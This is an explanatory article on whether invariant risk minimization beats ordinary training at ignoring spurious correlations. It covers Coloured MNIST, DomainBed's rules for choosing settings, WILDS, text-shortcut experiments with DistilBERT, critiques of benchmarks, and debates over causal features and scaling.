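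Augmentation alone can remove an unstable cue. For example, a network trained on images of each object in random colours cannot rely on colour. But the user has to know or guess which cue to vary. Randomising colour on Coloured MNIST would give away which cue the methods are supposed to learn to ignore, so the researchers used no augmentation there.

### Why held-out training data favour colour

Someone has to choose the penalty weight, the learning rate and the other settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for doing so, because any such rule assumes something about how the test data relate to the training data. They compared three rules:

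| Data used to choose settings | ERM, all seven data sets | IRM, all seven data sets | ERM, reversed colour | IRM, reversed colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| A held-out training environment | 63.8% | 62.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 30.0% | 65.2% |

The two-cue example shows why the first rule, picking the network with the highest validation accuracy, fails when colour reverses. On held-out training examples, copying colour is right 85% of the time and copying shape 75%, so the rule picks a network that uses colour even if other settings produced one that uses shape. Because the IRM penalty lowers validation accuracy when it works, the rule tends to discard the settings where IRM succeeded. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives the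 same reason for the low scores of many methods on DomainBed.

Holding out a whole training environment does not solve the problem. Colour predicts the label better than shape in both training environments, so a model that relies on colour scores higher whichever one is held out. With only two training environments, holding one out also leaves IRM with a single environment during the search, so it has no other environment to compare it with.

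Choosing settings by accuracy on the test environment raised IRM's accuracy there to 65.2%, but ERM's only to 30.0%. The penalty can therefore make the network use shape, but accuracy on the training environments can't be used to identify the settings that do so. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call choosing settings on the test environment oracle selection, and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods because it requires labelled test data. Anyone with such data could also use it to retrain the last layer.

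The usual DomainBed score for Coloured MNIST, about 52% for almost every method, is an average over three test environments. Ordinary training (ERM) scored 72.7% and 73.2% in the two environments where colour usually agrees with the label, and 10.0% in the reversed one. When the model was tested on either of the first two, its training data included the reversed environment. Colour then agreed with the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled training images, so ERM learned shape.

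### WILDS and later benchmarks

Koh and colleagues released WILDS in 2021 to test methods on changes that arise in practice. It contains ten data sets, including satellite photographs and the tissue images from five hospitals. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that accuracy on WILDS still dropped substantially between environments, even for methods that did very well on synthetic tasks. According to the literature review in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, IRM had no consistent advantage over ERM on WILDS.

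IRM still trailed ERM on PACS in a June 2026 comparison. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists an average of 83.8% for ERM and 81.1% for IRM. IRM was level with ERM on photographs but six points behind on sketches. Some newer methods did better than ERM. Fishr, which matches gradient variances, reached 85.5%, and GMoE reached 87.3%. GMoE changes the network's architecture and has no invariance penalty, so its lead is weak evidence about invariance objectives.

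These data sets may also have become too easy for large pre-trained models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) measured how much the environments within standard benchmarks differ and found that they overlap heavily. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, classifies many of the test images accurately without further training. The paper suggests that CLIP may have seen similar or identical images during pre-training.

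### Reversed shortcuts in text

In November 2026, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues published a more favourable result for IRM in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They used a frozen copy of DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers, then trained a linear classifier on these numbers, once with ERM and once with IRMv1. Any difference between the two classifiers therefore comes from the training objective.

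There were three tasks: judging whether an Amazon book review is helpful, sorting AG News articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their IMDB plot descriptions. The researchers created shortcuts in three ways:

1. **Generated by the label.** They inserted a word that usually matched the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of". It matched in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never at test. They also flipped 20% of the training labels, so that the real content of the text would not dominate.
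2. **Confounding.** A hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misrepresented this variable 1% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and always at test.
3. **Selection.** They inserted nothing, but chose texts so that an existing feature usually matched the label. For book reviews the feature was the star rating, and for the other two tasks it was the length of the text. The match rates were again 70% and 90% in training and zero at test.

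The table shows test accuracy, with ERM first and IRM second, averaged over three runs.

| Shortcut | Amazon reviews | AG News | IMDB plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the label | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

IRM beat ERM in all nine comparisons, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. But on held-out data resembling the training data, it did worse than ERM in all nine cases, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Anyone using such data to choose between them would therefore have picked ERM every time.

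Grunenwald and colleagues then varied how much the shortcut's reliability differed between the two training environments. Even a small difference was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and its test accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. With no difference, IRM behaves like ERM.

Label noise affected ERM more than IRM. With label-generated shortcuts on the Amazon reviews, ERM's test accuracy fell from 41.2% with no flipped labels to 6.1% with a quarter flipped, while IRM's stayed at about 67%. On AG News, ERM did better than IRM without flipped labels (80.7% against 73.3%) but much worse with a quarter flipped (30.9% against 80.5%). ERM can do well despite a shortcut if the rest of the text predicts the label well enough.

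These noise figures come from the search for a penalty weight, which used accuracy on the reversed test data and so counts as oracle selection. This probably made little difference for the label-generated and selection shortcuts, because all four candidate weights beat ERM in 23 of the 24 combinations of task, shortcut and noise level. The advantage under confounding is less certain, because ERM beat every IRM setting in all 12 confounding combinations in the same search, despite the paper's claim that all versions of IRM consistently outperformed ERM.

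### Biographies and actors' names

Inserted words are artificial, so the researchers also used a correlation already in the data. Bias in Bios is a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled by profession and gender. The researchers paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one, such as physician and nurse. They sampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's majority 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never at test. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels.

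Across ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM, and IRM was ahead on every pair. The gain was larger for the five pairs with the most similar biographies, where accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3%. It was smaller for the five least similar pairs, from 58.4% to 85.3%, because ERM could already separate those professions by their vocabulary. On attorneys and paralegals, however, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to only 47.1%, which is below chance.

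A test with film reviews showed that a strong penalty can have drawbacks. The researchers replaced some actors' names with Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. This rule held all the time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. They then tested each review with no substituted name, with the name that matched its label, and with the wrong name.

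| Method | No substituted name | Fitting name | Wrong name | All test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% | 73.9% |
| IRM, penalty weight 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% | 70.4% |

The strong penalty made IRM much less sensitive to the names but also less accurate overall. A penalty weight of 10 gave 74.5% overall, slightly above ERM, but a wrong name still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points compared with no substituted name. At a weight of 100, the average drop was 4.9 points. This average understates the remaining dependence on names because a wrong name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points and raised it on positive reviews by 5.1 points, and the two effects partly cancel.

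These experiments are strong evidence that IRM can remove a text shortcut when the environments expose it, but weaker evidence about ordinary use. Inserted words are easier to isolate than differences in style or tone, and even in the biographies the researchers set the strength of the correlation. The classes were also balanced in every environment. If their proportions had differed between environments, the best prediction from the same text could have differed too.

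The linear classifier avoids two of IRM's known problems. It has 768 weights for a two-class task and is trained on at least 70,000 texts in the main experiments, so it cannot easily memorise the exceptions. A strong penalty also cannot stop the network from learning the features, because they are fixed. Grunenwald and colleagues name fully trained language models as a next step.

An earlier study with less carefully designed environments, by Dranker, He and Belinkov in 2021, had less encouraging results when it tested IRM on the MultiNLI sentence pairs. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, IRM had limited benefits when the environments were text genres, but did better when they were designed to differ in how common a known bias was. This is probably because the link between a word such as "never" and the label may stay the same across genres, in which case the penalty does little to discourage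 the model from relying on it. Designing better environments, however, required knowing the bias in advance.

### Benchmarks in which the shortcut keeps working

ERM may do well on natural data because relying on shortcuts does not lower its accuracy on the tests used. In the two-cue example, colour predicts the label better than shape does until colour disagrees with the label 25% of the time, so the method that relies more on colour would score higher on a test where they disagree less often than that.

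Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most leading benchmarks do not expose the harm of relying on shortcuts. On these benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like the training data also tend to be more accurate on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If the shortcuts were harmful at test, models that made better use of them would be more accurate on data like the training data but less accurate on OOD data. The researchers derive the conditions under which a test exposes this harm and find that few data sets meet them. They suggest looking for natural events that break a correlation, such as a pandemic.

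*Spawrious* (2023) similarly reports that, apart from Coloured MNIST, the DomainBed data sets have no explicit link between environment and label. It adds that in the WILDS satellite images, the mix of labels differs between Africa and other regions, but the test images come from later years and do not reverse that correlation.

Averaging accuracy over all test images can also hide the harm. If colour kept its training link to the label in 90% of test images and the link reversed in the other 10%, a model that copied colour would score 77.5% overall, and one that copied shape would score 75%. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for such hidden groups and found coherent subsets of test images on which accuracy on the line did not hold.

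Label noise also affects whether a shortcut does harm. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained networks on a version of Coloured MNIST with different amounts of label noise. With little noise, networks that were more accurate on data like the training data were also more accurate on OOD data. With more noise, the networks that were more accurate on data like the training data were less accurate on OOD data. The same reversal appeared on satellite images with noisy labels, but not when training stopped before the networks had fitted every example. Coloured MNIST and the biography test both flip a quarter of the training labels, which makes the stable cue less predictive and favours the shortcut. IRM may therefore have a smaller advantage over ordinary training on data with cleaner labels.

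*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), which added artificial correlations to clinical data, supports the idea that the shortcut has to be both strong and reversed. Specialised methods clearly beat ERM only when the correlation was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it flipped. Even then, they performed far worse than a model trained without the added correlation.

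Better benchmarks would therefore probably show larger gains for invariance methods, but not how often such reversals happen in practice. If reversals are rare, ERM's good average results are a fair guide for most users, though not for someone who needs protection against the worst case.

### When unstable or non-causal features help

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the causal argument for invariance on tables of named variables, using 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they drew on research in the field to pick the variables that almost certainly influence the outcome, and a wider set that arguably do. In the diabetes task, education and past smoking counted as causes, while high blood pressure counted as an effect.

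In all 16 tasks, models that used every available variable were more accurate than models that used only causes of the outcome, both in the training environments and in new ones. Their accuracy also fell no more than that of the causal models when the environment changed. Adding known effects of the outcome to the causal models' inputs improved accuracy in new environments. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, methods such as IRM and V-REx did about as well as standard models trained only on the causal variables.

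Nastl and Hardt say this does not contradict the theory, which guarantees the best worst-case result under arbitrarily large changes. In their simulations, causal variables became the best choice only after a strong change. They conclude that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, and that supporters of causal methods should produce real data sets on which those methods succeed.

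In reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that the models that used every variable benefited from non-causal features that happened to be stable, while several of the variables chosen as causes had an unstable link to the outcome. This defends the invariance principle well, since the principle allows a stable effect such as high blood pressure and rejects an unstable cause. It is a weaker defence of IRM and V-REx, which had data from several environments and still did not outperform ordinary training.

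An unstable feature can also help if it is a proxy for an unmeasured variable. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome $Y$ is the sum of two causes, $C_1$ and $C_2$, plus noise, and only $C_2$ is observed. A third variable, $X$, equals $C_1$ minus $C_2$, plus its own noise, so it contains information about the unobserved cause.

The causes and the noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Predicting $Y$ from $C_2$ alone gives a mean squared error of 2. The best linear rule using $C_2$ and $X$ is $1.5\,C_2 + 0.5\,X$, which has an error of 1.5. If the average of $C_1$ rises by 2 in a new environment, the error grows to 6 without $X$ but only to 2.5 with it. But adding noise to the measurement of $X$ makes the rule that uses it worse, and once the added noise has a variance above 2, it is better to drop $X$.

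Neither choice is best in every environment, so Zuo and Wang choose the variables separately for each one. Their method looks at unlabelled data from the new environment, where extra noise would show up as a higher variance of $X$ and a change in $C_1$ would show up as a different average. It learns from the training environments which of these signs mean that $X$ is still useful. The method improved on fixed choices of variables in simulations and two applications, although the gains in predicting income from census data were small. It cannot work if harmful and harmless changes leave the same signs in the unlabelled data.

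In the two-cue example, unlabelled test data would reveal the reversal, because shape and colour agree in only 30% of test cases, compared with 65% and 70% in the two training environments. But to learn that such a drop means colour is unreliable, the method would need a training environment in which relying on colour had already led to wrong predictions.

### Whether varied data make the objective unnecessary

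Lopez-Paz, a co-author of both IRM and DomainBed, wrote in a December 2026 essay that the evidence that IRM is better than ERM "was limited". He names the scaling hypothesis as the main objection to his case for invariance. According to this hypothesis, a model given enough data would see every correlation in every environment and would learn through ordinary training which ones are reliable.

The two-cue example supports part of this argument. If more than about 13% of the pooled training data came from the reversed environment, colour's correlation with the label would fall below shape's, and the ERM predictor would follow shape whenever the cues disagreed. DomainBed's results agree with this, since ERM reached about 73% accuracy on Coloured MNIST when the training data included the reversed environment. But the threshold doesn't depend on the amount of data, so if only 1% came from the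 reversed environment, ERM would still follow colour, however many examples it had.

It is hard to tell from benchmark scores how far large models have overcome the problem. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, warn that data sets collected from the web cover so many domains that they may include the test domains. A high score may then show only that the training data were varied enough for this test, not how the model would handle an unfamiliar environment.

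Accuracy can still drop on new data sets when classifiers use features from large language models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal features of such models to detect malicious prompts. With features from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 8.4 percentage points lower on data sets left out of training. Seven standard remedies changed accuracy on left-out data sets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. IRM was not among them, but the result is a problem for advocates of both large-scale pre-training and methods designed to close the gap, since neither closed it here.

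Olawale Salaudeen, who led the two critiques of OOD benchmarks, also disputes that training a model on very large data sets guarantees it will be accurate in use. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, he says that some critical situations call for models that are more robust to spurious correlations. Lopez-Paz argues against the scaling hypothesis on the grounds that the world keeps producing new environments, so a model in use will always meet some data unlike its training data.

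That reply explains why the problem is likely to persist, but it does not show that an invariance objective would solve it. If a correlation holds in every training environment and breaks only after deployment, neither ERM nor IRM would have penalised the model for relying on it.
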